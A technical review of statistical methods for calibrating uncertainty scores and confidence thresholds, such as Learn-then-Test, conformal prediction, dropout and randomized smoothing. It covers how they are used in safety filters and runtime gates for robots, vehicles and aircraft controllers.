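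Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a fixed list of thresholds with the Bonferroni correction, but their experiments omit it. Their code tries every calibration score as a threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes. On a set of common-sense questions with a target error of 5%, the code found a passing threshold for one language model in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data, and the average test error in those splits was 5.5%. Even with the correction, δ limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold across all attempts, including those that return none. When a procedure rarely finds a threshold, those it does find are more likely to have passed by chance.

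### How many cases a rare error takes

If none of the *m* accepted outputs is an error, the bound *b* satisfies (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. For δ = 0.05, *m* needs to be roughly 3 divided by the target error rate.

| Error rate to support | No errors | One error | No errors, best of ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 528 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 5,296 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 52,981 |

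These are counts of accepted outputs, so if a gate accepts 80% of its inputs, the engineers need about 37,400 inputs to get 29,956 accepted outputs. If the threshold is fixed in advance, they need to label only the accepted outputs.

A gate that only just meets its target will probably fail the test. If its true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of 29,956 outputs without an error is 5%. Even a gate with an error rate of 1 in 100,000 has only a 74% chance of passing.

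### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a threshold as a series of statistical tests. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that the true error rate is above the target. The p-value is the probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer if the true rate were exactly at the target, so a small p-value is evidence that the threshold is acceptable. A Bonferroni correction across these tests is stricter than necessary when neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same outputs.

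In fixed-sequence testing, the engineers order the candidate thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to loosest. They compare each p-value with the full δ and stop at the first failure. They can approve a bad threshold only if the earliest bad one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ, so they don't need to correct for the number of candidates.

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 calibration cases, a target of 2% and δ = 0.05.

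| Accepted | Wrong | p-value | Fixed sequence | Bonferroni (limit 0.0125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.003 | Pass | Pass |
| 700 | 5 | 0.005 | Pass | Pass |
| 800 | 8 | 0.021 | Pass | Fail |
| 900 | 14 | 0.2 | Stop | Fail |

The fixed sequence lets the gate accept 800 outputs instead of 700. However, the first candidate must not be so strict that it accepts fewer than 149 outputs, because then it cannot pass at 2% even if none of them is an error.

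Learn-then-Test guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data, every approved threshold meets the target. The engineers can therefore choose any approved threshold, even if they use the same calibration data to make the choice.

The method can also test several requirements at once by taking the largest of their p-values. This could be used to set a gate's thresholds on a dropout score and a vote share together. Angelopoulos and colleagues similarly set two thresholds on CIFAR-10, one for rejecting unfamiliar images and another for the size of the label set. They aimed to reject at most 5% of familiar images and to miss the true label on at most 1% of those accepted. The resulting gate rejected more than 99% of images from ImageNet.

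### Conformal intervals from dropout

Split conformal prediction turns an uncertainty score into an interval or set with a chosen interval coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, list the variance across dropout passes among the scores it can use. For a network that estimates distance, the steps are:

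1. For each of *n* calibration cases, compute the mean f(x) and standard deviation u(x) of the dropout passes.
2. Divide the size of the error by the standard deviation: s = |y − f(x)| / u(x).
3. Choose the allowed miss rate α. Sort the values of *s* and let *q* be the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, return the interval f(x) ± q·u(x).

With 1,000 cases and α = 0.1, *q* is the 901st smallest value. If *q* is 2.6, a frame with a mean of 10.2 metres and a dropout standard deviation of 0.5 has an interval of 8.9 to 11.5 metres. A vehicle could continue only if the lower end exceeded its stopping distance. The method works because a new case's *s* is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration values. It corrects the low average coverage of raw dropout intervals, but if u(x) ranks inputs badly, the intervals will be too wide for some inputs and too narrow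 for others.

The coverage guarantee holds on average over new inputs and possible calibration sets. For any one calibration set, the actual coverage can be below the target. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, it is typically between 88% and 92%.

This difference matters more for rare errors. A conformal interval with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires only 9,999 calibration cases, a third as many as the binomial bound requires. But there is a 37% chance that the resulting interval misses more often than that.

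The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so the miss rate can be higher among those the gate accepts. If a gate accepts the half of inputs with the narrowest intervals, a 10% miss rate overall could mean 20% among accepted inputs. To avoid this, engineers can fix the acceptance rule first and compute *q* only from the calibration cases it accepts.

### Conformal prediction with smoothed scores

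Angelopoulos and Bates also list the variance under small random changes to the input as a possible u(x). This choice gives valid intervals on ordinary inputs but no protection against an attacker. Zargarbashi and colleagues extend the conformal guarantee to attacked inputs, using the half-space argument from randomized smoothing. Their proxy certificate is one application, but their theorem covers any yes-or-no error, such as leaving the true label out of a set of labels, that never becomes more likely as the rule becomes more cautious.

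The engineers add noise to each calibration input and each new input, and compute the sets from the noisy copies. As with the proxy certificate, an attack can raise the miss rate, so they have to calibrate for a stricter target. With σ = 0.5, keeping the miss rate at 10% under attacks of length 0.25 requires calibrating for 3.7%, which allows 17 misses in 500 calibration cases. Each new input takes one forward pass, and the guarantee holds on average over inputs and noise.

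Using more computation for calibration makes the method less conservative. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues' proxy approved 37.5% of images at radius 0.5 when calibrated with one noisy copy per image, and 49.8% when calibrated with 20,000. With 20,000 copies, it also approved 38.9% at radius 0.75, where it could not approve any with one copy.

### A good average can hide a bad group

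None of these guarantees applies to each input separately. Suppose 760 of the 800 accepted frames come from daytime and include 3 errors, while the other 40 come from dusk and include 5. The overall bound is still 1.8%, but the observed error rate at dusk is 12.5% and its upper bound is nearly 25%. The overall bound is therefore not reliable for a vehicle that operates mostly at dusk.

Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. Engineers can calibrate separately for each group they can identify in advance, such as day and dusk, but each group needs enough cases. They should also check coverage separately for narrow and wide intervals, since a gate mostly accepts the narrow ones.

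Every bound also depends on how engineers define an error. On open-ended questions, Dong and Shinnou count an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.6. Their guarantee limits how often answers fail that test, which may differ from how often they are false.

### Exchangeability and how it fails

Cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, so a new case differs from the calibration cases only by chance. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. The conformal guarantee requires only exchangeability, while the binomial bounds rely on independent draws.

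Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested the vision-language model Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. Accepting only the confident answers, 63.7% of the total, lowered the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%. Ortiz then cut the video frames from 18 to 6. The model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, which Ortiz takes as evidence that the model does not recognize when it lacks information.

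However, the gate performed better under the shift than this conclusion suggests, because at the same threshold the acceptance rate fell to 53.7% and the error rate stayed at about 9%. The sample is also small. Even before the shift, 18 errors among 191 accepted answers only support a claim that the error rate is below about 14%, without any correction for choosing the threshold.

When a gate makes repeated decisions within one drive or robot task, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they carry much less information than separate cases. At 30 frames per second, 29,956 error-free frames amount to 17 minutes of video. If the scene changes only every ten seconds, that is about 100 independent cases, and the upper bound on the error rate is 3% instead of 0.01%. The gate's decisions also affect later inputs, because braking changes what the camera records next.

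Small error rates also add up over many decisions. If a gate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per decision, a task with 1,000 decisions has up to a 10% chance of at least one error. The usual remedy is to treat the whole task, or episode, as one case and count it as an error if the gate fails at any point. The calibration set must then contain enough independent episodes, which are hard to collect.

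### A robot study with unseen tasks

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) calibrated a gate by episode for a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A small extra network computes a failure score from the model's internal activations at each step, and the gate raises an alarm when the score first crosses a threshold. The score uses neither dropout nor smoothing, but the calibration would work the same way with either.

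They used Learn-then-Test with δ = 0.1 to set two limits at once, one on the share of successful episodes with a false alarm and one on the share of failures with an alarm no later than the moment the failure became apparent. They repeated this in 14 simulation runs, each with 158 to 209 calibration episodes. When the data could not support both targets, the procedure returned no threshold.

Every threshold it returned met both targets on new episodes of familiar tasks. The next table shows the results on unseen tasks, where the guarantee does not apply.

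| Targets: false alarms / early detection | Runs with a threshold | Average false alarms | Runs meeting false-alarm target | Average early detection | Runs meeting detection target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 15% / at least 15% | 7 of 14 | 9.8% | 86% | 27.1% | 71% |
| at most 20% / at least 35% | 7 of 14 | 15.5% | 71% | 37.0% | 57% |
| at most 30% / at least 45% | 7 of 14 | 24.5% | 86% | 50.6% | 57% |
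| at most 40% / at least 55% | 10 of 14 | 43.3% | 60% | 66.6% | 80% |
| at most 50% / at least 65% | 10 of 14 | 59.2% | 40% | 77.6% | 90% |

The targets are modest, since a gate that meets a target of catching 35% of failures in time may still miss the other 65%. When false alarms were limited to 10%, the procedure could not support any useful detection target in half of the runs.

Podolinsky and colleagues compare these results with an ordinary conformal threshold. At targets of 15% and above, that threshold met its false-alarm target on unseen tasks in at most 21% of runs. The comparison favours Learn-then-Test because its percentages leave out the runs in which it returned no threshold, while the conformal figures include all 14. Learn-then-Test also builds in a safety margin. At the 20% target, it averaged 10.4% false alarms on familiar tasks, compared with 19.2% for the conformal threshold,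 so its rate could rise further on unseen tasks before exceeding the target. This margin helps but guarantees nothing under shift. The percentages are also rough, because the 14 runs included only ten different sets of unseen tasks.

The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common failures are. About 58% of the calibration episodes were failures, so at the 20% and 35% targets at least 71% of alarms should be genuine. If 5% of episodes failed in use, the same targets would guarantee only 8%.

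### Thresholds that adapt during use

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the gate while the robot moves. One controller pursues the task, and a second, trained for safety, is the fallback. A learned function predicts how safe the next state will be. One step later, the system computes an updated safety value and checks whether the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current margin. It then updates the allowed miss rate:

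αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the long-run target, λ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01. Lowering αₜ widens the margin, so the system uses the fallback more often. If αₜ starts at 0.2, five misses in a row bring it to zero and force the system to use the fallback.

The method does not require exchangeability. It guarantees that the average miss rate after T steps is within 17/T of the target at these settings if αₜ starts at 0.2. That margin is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100. The guarantee allows many misses close together, and it covers errors in the learned safety value, not collisions.

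In simulation, a car drove towards goals among obstacles for 1,000 steps. Without a gate, it spent an average of 287 steps in states that the learned function rated unsafe, compared with 140 with a fixed threshold and 36 with the adaptive one. Each gate used the fallback for about 430 steps, so the adaptive threshold did not do better by using it more often. With either gate, the car reached far fewer goals, about 1.2 per run instead of 5.9. The learned function was also used to score the runs, so the results do not show how many collisions the gates prevented.

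### What to log and when to recalibrate

For every decision, the system should record the score, the threshold, the software version, the number of passes and whether the gate accepted the output. It should also record the reason for each rejection, because a rise in unreadable outputs needs a different fix from a rise in low-confidence ones. Ortiz's gate, for example, rejects an answer if the output is unreadable or if the confidence is missing or too low.

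The acceptance rate can be measured without labels, so it gives the quickest warning of drift. If a gate accepted 80% of 1,000 calibration cases, the difference between that rate and the rate on the next 1,000 independent cases has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A fall to 74% is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. A stable acceptance rate is only weak evidence against drift, because the network may be confidently wrong about the new inputs.

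To detect a rise in the error rate among accepted outputs, people have to label a random sample of them. Suppose they check 300 a week and raise an alarm at 8 or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, a false alarm occurs in about 1% of weeks. The alarm has a 98% chance of being triggered in the first week if the rate rises to 5%, but only a 25% chance if it rises to 2%. Adding up errors over several weeks makes smaller increases detectable. Engineers should also label some rejected outputs, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a looser threshold would be safe. Podolinsky and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of episodes that fail, which determines how far to trust an alarm.

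Engineers should recalibrate the gate after any change to the network, the dropout rate, the noise level, the number of passes or the sensors, and before using the system on a new kind of task. They should also recalibrate when the acceptance rate or the audited error rate moves outside its normal range. Until they have enough new labelled cases, they should set a stricter threshold or use the fallback more often, because the old guarantee no longer applies.

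Podolinsky and colleagues' calibration takes under 2 milliseconds, so nearly all the effort goes into collecting and labelling cases. Zargarbashi and colleagues can recalibrate their proxy on recent unlabelled inputs by running the full smoothing certificate on them. This restores the limit on answers an attacker has changed, but it cannot show whether the network has become less accurate.

Each recalibration can also set a bad threshold by chance. A team that recalibrates every week with δ = 0.05 could set 2.6 bad thresholds a year on average. Using δ = 0.001 reduces this to about one in 19 years, but raises the error-rate bound for 8 errors in 800 from 1.8% to about 2.6%.

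## Using the scores in robots, vehicles and other controllers

A controller issues new commands many times a second, so its designers have to decide both when to reject an output and how the machine should move while the uncertainty score is high.

### Three ways to act on a score

The simplest design switches to a fallback when the score crosses a threshold, so the fallback has to work wherever the switch happens. There may be no such fallback around pedestrians. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) gives the example of a learned controller that plans to pass a pedestrian on the left while the safety controller plans to pass on the right. A gradual handover that blends the two commands could steer the robot into the pedestrian.

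A controller can instead slow down in proportion to the score. If a robot halves its speed when predictions become doubtful, its braking distance falls to about a quarter, so even a roughly scaled score gives some protection. Kahn and colleagues (2017) similarly penalized fast movements more heavily when their collision predictions disagreed. Lütjens and colleagues extended that system but removed the link to speed, because slowing down is not always safe, for example on a highway.

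The third option is to widen a safety margin as the uncertainty grows. This option requires the most accurate score, because the controller subtracts the score from a physical distance or speed. A score that ranks inputs well but is three times too small can still work in a switch, since engineers can set the threshold on held-out data, but in a safety margin it leaves too little room and can cause a collision.

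### A margin that grows with uncertainty

A control barrier function, *h*, is positive while a machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For a robot near an obstacle, *h* can be the distance left before the robot gets too close. The controller allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a constant chosen by the designer. With 2 m of margin and α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s. When 1 m is left, the limit is 0.5 m/s. A robot that always moves at the limit has a margin of 2e^(−0.5t) metres after *t* seconds, which never reaches zero.

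The rule depends on predicting how a command will move the robot. If a neural network makes that prediction, the controller has to allow for its errors. Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, use the condition

E[C] − ζ − c·SD[C] ≥ 0, with C = dh/dt + αh

C is the slack in the original rule, E[C] is its predicted average and SD[C] is its standard deviation. ζ is an optional fixed margin. The number of standard deviations, *c*, is 1.28 if the rule must hold with 90% probability and 2 for about 97.7%.

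Suppose the predicted approach speed has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and the designer sets *c* to 2 and ζ to zero. The controller subtracts 0.4 m/s from the 1.0 m/s limit, which leaves 0.6 m/s. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 m/s, the controller should have subtracted 1.2 m/s, and the robot should be backing away at 0.2 m/s. At a predicted speed of 0.6 m/s, the robot has a 25% chance of exceeding the 1.0 m/s limit, instead of the intended 2.3%.

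One breach does not cause a collision, but errors from gaps in the training data tend to persist. For example, on a slope that the training data did not cover, a robot might always move 0.6 m/s faster towards an obstacle than predicted. If the controller assumes a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the robot reaches the danger boundary after 3.6 seconds, even though the controller commands it to back away near the end. With the correct value of 0.6 m/s, the robot settles 1.2 m from the boundary. The adaptive margin of Huriot and colleagues could help because it widens after observed errors, but it would have to react within those few seconds.

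Sometimes no available command satisfies the condition, for example when the robot should back away but has a wall behind it. Ataei and Dhiman's controller then retrains the network on the data it already has. If that fails, it scales the uncertainty down until some command passes. Scaling it down removes the protection when the uncertainty is greatest, so a separate fallback such as hard braking would be safer for most ground robots. The probability guarantee covers only one short time step, and Ataei and Dhiman recommend adding a planner that looks further ahead.

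### Dropout systems from 2017 to 2024

*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) used dropout to decide when a network in training may control a robot. An expert controller supplies the right action at every step, and the network learns to copy it. The network also proposes actions in several dropout passes. If enough of these proposals are close to the expert's action, the robot carries out their average. Otherwise, it follows the expert. If the required share is 60%, for example, the network would take control when 7 of 10 proposals were close enough. Checking only the average could miss proposals scattered widely around the expert's action.

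In a simulation of a running robot, this rule kept the combined system's reward as high as when the expert always acted, and the network learned about as fast as under riskier rules. For a simulated car that had to leave a room using noisy distance measurements, a simpler check on the distance between the two actions was also safe, but the network learned less well. Menda and colleagues measured safety by total reward, so the results do not include a collision rate. The rule also needs the expert's action at every step, so it is useful for training but rarely for a robot in service.

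Lütjens and colleagues built uncertainty into the choice of movement. Several networks, each run with dropout, predict the probability of a collision for each candidate heading and speed. The controller picks the movement with the lowest cost:

λᵥ Var(P) + λ꜀ E(P) + λ_g t

E(P) and Var(P) are the mean and variance of the predicted collision probability, *t* is the estimated time to the goal, and the λ values are weights. Suppose two movements take equally long and the first two weights are 1. One movement has a mean collision probability of 0.05 and a variance of 0.04, for a total of 0.09. The other has a mean of 0.08 and a variance of 0.001, for a total of 0.081. The controller picks the second movement, which has a higher mean but a lower total because its predictions agree more closely.

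The system learned in a simulation with one moving obstacle. Its uncertainty score averaged 0.36 in familiar conditions and rose in all four tests with disturbed sensors:

| Disturbance | Uncertainty score | Collisions compared with ignoring variance |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to position and velocity | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 | About the same |
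| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

A high score therefore did not always lead to a safer movement. The score failed more seriously when Lütjens and colleagues trained the system on pedestrians who cooperate to avoid a collision and tested it on ones who do not. Unfamiliar pedestrian behaviour was one of the dangers that motivated the project, but the score barely rose, so a gate based on it would have missed the change. The researchers suggest that the uncooperative pedestrians may not have given the network unusual inputs, or that dropout was overconfident.

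*Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) tested both dropout and noisy inputs on simulated air traffic. Every 12 seconds, a network on each aircraft chose to slow down, hold speed or accelerate, to keep aircraft at least 3 nautical miles apart. The network was trained on one layout of routes and tested on three others. The table shows how many aircraft left the airspace without a conflict, averaged over 50 simulations.

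| Route layout | Original network | Dropout | Vote over noisy inputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 27.21 | 28.60 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 30.00 | 29.93 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 26.20 | 25.40 | 25.05 |

Each method helped, but combining them never beat the better of the two. In denser traffic, the combination raised layout C's result from 18.80 to 29.20.

The dropout result does not show that repeated sampling helps. As the paper describes it, the system makes five dropout passes, counts the chosen actions and draws one action at random in proportion to the counts. This is statistically the same as making one dropout pass and using its action, so the improvement must come from using a randomly thinned network to choose the action. The system also has no gate, because it never uses disagreement between passes to reject an action.

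Vogt and colleagues (2023) proposed a three-stage gate for the road-scene network described earlier. As uncertainty rises, the system would first issue a warning, then slow the vehicle, then move it to a safe state. They tested the score on recorded images but did not control a vehicle or set thresholds for the stages. For networks trained only on daytime or clear-weather images, dropout scores from five passes at a dropout rate of 0.2 had a rank correlation with the true error of 0.77 at night, 0.71 in rain, 0.68 at dawn and 0.66 in snow.

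Those correlations are high enough to be useful, but they do not justify the paper's claim that the method guarantees expected performance. A rank correlation does not measure whether the score is the right size, and the road test had no softmax score for comparison. The score is also an average over the whole image. If a pedestrian fills 0.5% of the pixels and the dropout passes split three to two on all of them, the average rises by only about 0.002. The typical score in the video tests was around 0.03, so this gate could detect nightfall or snow but would easily miss uncertainty about a single pedestrian.

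### What happened when dropout set the margin

Ataei and Dhiman tested several uncertainty methods as inputs to the barrier rule. They began with a one-dimensional function that had gaps in its training data. They concluded that methods based on disagreement, such as dropout and ensembles, are accurate only away from the training data, because disagreement can shrink towards zero as data accumulate even though the noise remains.

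Their figures support this for anchored ensembles, in which training pulls each network's weights towards its own random values. The ensembles' calibration error was 0.49 near the training data and 0.20 away from it. Dropout's error rose from 0.29 near the data to 0.51 away from it, so dropout was less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, as in the experiments by Djupskås and colleagues.

DADEE combines an anchored ensemble with another network that learns to predict the size of the errors. Its calibration error was below 0.1 both near the data and away from them. Ataei and Dhiman then used the methods to steer a simulated wheeled robot around a couch while it learned how its commands moved it. The next table gives the failure rate over the steps where the barrier rule was restricting the robot. Ignoring uncertainty gave a rate of 0.242.

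| Method | Required probability 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.089 | 0.042 | 0.037 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.058 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| Error-predicting network alone | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| DADEE | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

At a required probability of 0.5, *c* is zero, so the controller subtracts essentially no margin. Even so, the failure rate fell from 0.242 to between 0.044 and 0.089 for the three methods that average several predictions. Averaging probably makes the predictions more accurate, which would explain why the method with a single prediction network still failed at a rate of 0.217.

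From left to right, the margin cut failures by a factor of about 15 for the anchored ensemble but only 2.4 for dropout, which hardly improved beyond a required probability of 0.6. This suggests that dropout often gave too small a margin when it mattered. DADEE's lead over the anchored ensemble, 0.003 against 0.004, is too small to mean much with 20 laps per setting.

Dropout also made the margin unsteady because new masks changed the variance from one input to the next. Reusing masks reduced this problem. Computing a command took 0.41 seconds on a desktop processor, so a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 41 cm between commands.

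### Planning only where the model is reliable

Recent work on learned controllers often uses ensembles instead of dropout. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble in a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed command and replaces it if necessary. The filter plans several steps ahead, searching for a sequence of commands whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed one. The sequence must keep the machine within its limits and end in a region where a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

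Each network in the ensemble predicts both the next state and its noise. The filter uses the noise to draw a region around each planned state, which grows as the plan extends further. It does not add the networks' disagreement to this region. Instead, it requires every part of the plan to have a high enough certainty ratio:

G = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

If the noise variance is 0.04 and the disagreement variance is 0.01, G is 0.8. If the disagreement variance rises to 0.16, G falls to 0.2, and a filter that requires at least 0.5 would have to find another plan. Because the filter keeps the machine away from states where the networks disagree, it avoids the main weakness of a margin based on disagreement, which is relying on the exact size of a large and poorly known error.

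Because G is a ratio, more noise can let the same disagreement pass. With a noise variance of 0.40, a disagreement of 0.16 gives a G of 0.71 and passes, so designers may want a separate limit on disagreement. If all the networks make the same mistake, G stays close to 1 and the filter cannot detect it.

Frauenknecht and colleagues proved that the regions contain every state the machine could reach, provided that the ensemble's average prediction is correct wherever G is high, the noise estimate is not too low, and certain limits are known on how quickly the machine's behaviour changes. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the regions contained the outcomes of 100,000 runs.

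For the main experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the calculation in ways that remove the formal guarantee. On a simulated pendulum, the cart and a drone with 12 state variables, the simplified filter led to fewer violations than an earlier ensemble filter without a certainty requirement. The reduction was larger on the cart and the drone than on the pendulum. The machines performed their tasks about equally well with either filter. The planning problem is still slow to solve, and the researchers name real-time operation and hardware tests as future work.

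### Letting confidence set the strictness of a filter

A strict fixed safety filter slows down a competent controller, but a permissive one leaves little room for error when its assumptions fail. Borquez and Fisac's *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (October 2026) proposes adjusting the filter's strictness according to how familiar the current input is to the controller.

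The filter was tested on a simulated race car that steers directly from laser distance measurements. In its step-by-step version of the barrier rule, the margin may shrink by at most a fraction γ per step. With 2 m of margin, a γ of 0.55 allows a loss of 1.1 m and a γ of 0.08 allows 0.16 m. The confidence score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar input, so the filter lowers γ.

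The controller had trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners. Borquez and Fisac tested it for 60 laps per filter on tracks with sharper corners and right turns. They then reduced the tyre grip without changing the grip value the filter assumed.

| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Strict, γ = 0.08 | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
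| Permissive, γ = 0.55 | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The gain over the strict filter was about half a second per lap at low grip. Even if the laps were independent, zero crashes in 60 laps is compatible with a true crash rate of up to 5%.

The autoencoder cannot measure grip. Its confidence fell at sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low grip happened to be dangerous at those same corners. On a slippery but familiar corner, confidence could stay high and the filter would be permissive. Borquez and Fisac acknowledge that low confidence has to coincide with the places where the filter's assumptions fail.

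As long as the filter's assumptions hold, every allowed value of γ is safe, so a misleading score can only slow the system down. If those assumptions fail, a misleading score could still cause a crash. An engineer could replace the autoencoder's score with a dropout score and keep the filter's protection, though Borquez and Fisac did not test dropout.

### Controllers under attack

All the filters so far assume that the controller knows the machine's position, or at least that nobody is tampering with its sensors. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) deals with a network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images while an attacker changes the pixels. It uses neither dropout nor smoothing.

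The method first uses neural network verification, which calculates bounds on a network's output over a given range of inputs. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, these bounds form a box that contains every position estimate the network could have produced without the attack. The method then enlarges the box by the network's largest normal error so that it also contains the true position.

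The second part is reachability analysis. Before the aircraft moves, engineers calculate the states from which it can stay on the runway whatever disturbances occur. During use, the filter accepts a command only if it leads to such a state from every position in the box. Otherwise, it chooses the command with the best worst-case result.

In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, an attack with ε = 0.021 steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did 100,000 sampled paths consistent with the attacked images. Each step took 0.032 seconds. The box of possible positions briefly extended beyond the runway edge, but the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, which moved every possible position in a safe direction.

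When the limit is on how much each pixel can change (the maximum norm), verification has an advantage over smoothing because it applies that limit directly and has no sampling error. The advantage depends on image size. These images had only 8 × 16 pixels, so changing all 128 values by 0.021 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.24, which smoothing could plausibly cover. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the distance would be 8.1. However, verification becomes harder for larger networks, and the time and memory needed for the reachability calculation grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The safety proof covers machines that have one control input or that engineers can split into parts with one input each.

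The guarantee also requires a reliable limit on the network's normal error. Rober and colleagues propose measuring this limit after training, but an unfamiliar runway or unusual weather could produce larger errors. A gate for unfamiliar inputs would therefore still be useful alongside this filter.

### Smoothed control policies

Researchers have used randomized smoothing in control since at least 2021, mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards by trial and error. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds Gaussian noise to everything the controller observes and certifies a lower limit on the total reward over an episode, such as one drive.

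The proof is harder than for a single image because each change affects the controller's action, which affects the next observation, and the attacker can adapt to that. The paper extends the half-space argument to this case, so the bound Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) applies to whole episodes. Here *p* is the share of noisy episodes that reach a given reward without an attack, and *r* is the combined length of all the attacker's changes during the episode.

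Suppose a robot finishes 95% of its drives without a collision when noise with σ = 0.2 is added to its observations. If an attacker shifts the observations by 0.01 in each of 100 steps, the shifts have a combined length of 0.1, and the share of drives guaranteed to be collision-free falls to 87%. Over 1,000 steps, the combined length is 0.32 and the guaranteed share is 53%. Long drives therefore weaken the guarantee much as large images do.

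This kind of smoothing adds almost no delay, because engineers run the many noisy episodes beforehand and the controller needs only one noisy observation per step in use. But the result is one guarantee for the whole controller, so it doesn't provide a score for accepting or rejecting a particular command. The guarantee also assumes that the test episodes resemble real use, and it covers safety only if the reward measures safety. A controller could earn a high total reward by making fast progress and still have an occasional collision.

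*CROP* (2021) smooths the decision in each state to certify how far an attacker can change the observation without changing the chosen action. A gate could use this radius, but computing it requires repeated passes at every step. *CROP* also smooths the whole episode to give lower bounds on the total reward. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtained higher guaranteed rewards than the 2021 policy-smoothing method under larger attacks, especially in the video game Freeway. It also found that too much noise lowers the reward, just as it lowers accuracy in image classification.

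Voting over noisy inputs does not always produce a certificate. Guo and colleagues used five noisy copies per decision. At the usual error probability of 0.001, even five identical votes support a lower bound of only 25% on the true vote share, below the 50% needed to certify any radius. Their voting improved the simulated air traffic but gives no guarantee against an attacker. The clustered smoothing of Figueiredo and colleagues does certify individual commands for a drone or car, but the certificate guarantees only that the output falls in one of several boxes.

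### Putting the score into a safety argument

A developer who wants to put such a controller on the road needs a safety argument, a structured set of claims and evidence that the whole system is safe enough. The uncertainty score can support only part of this argument, which must also cover the training data, the tests and the operational design domain (the conditions the developer designed the system for, such as weather, lighting and speed).

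Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine these parts for a car that parks itself. The main requirement is that the moving car must not hit a pedestrian. They trace how the object detector could fail to meet this requirement and which conditions contribute, such as fog, poor light or a wet road. They turn these causes into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with a table of probabilities for each event.

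A Bayesian network estimates the probability that the car's detector is working safely. One input is the detector's uncertainty, measured with dropout. Other inputs describe how completely the training data cover the relevant situations, how thoroughly the developers tested the detector, and whether current conditions lie within the design domain. The network updates the probability as the car drives, using sensor data on the weather, road type and speed.

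An invented table shows why the combination can help:

| Dropout uncertainty | Clear weather | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the dropout score does not change in fog, the weather sensor still lowers the estimate from 0.99 to 0.85. A gate that requires 0.95 would then stop the car, but a gate that used only the dropout score would let it continue. The sensor compensates for a known weakness of dropout, at least in conditions the developers listed in advance.

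The output's accuracy depends on the numbers in the framework's tables. Experts first estimate many of these numbers, and developers can later update them from simulations. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the system in a driving simulator but did not report how often it was right. They also used simulation data to learn the limits of the design domain, but the published rules contradict each other. With the other conditions the same, one rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain. Developers would need to catch such errors before using the result in a gate.

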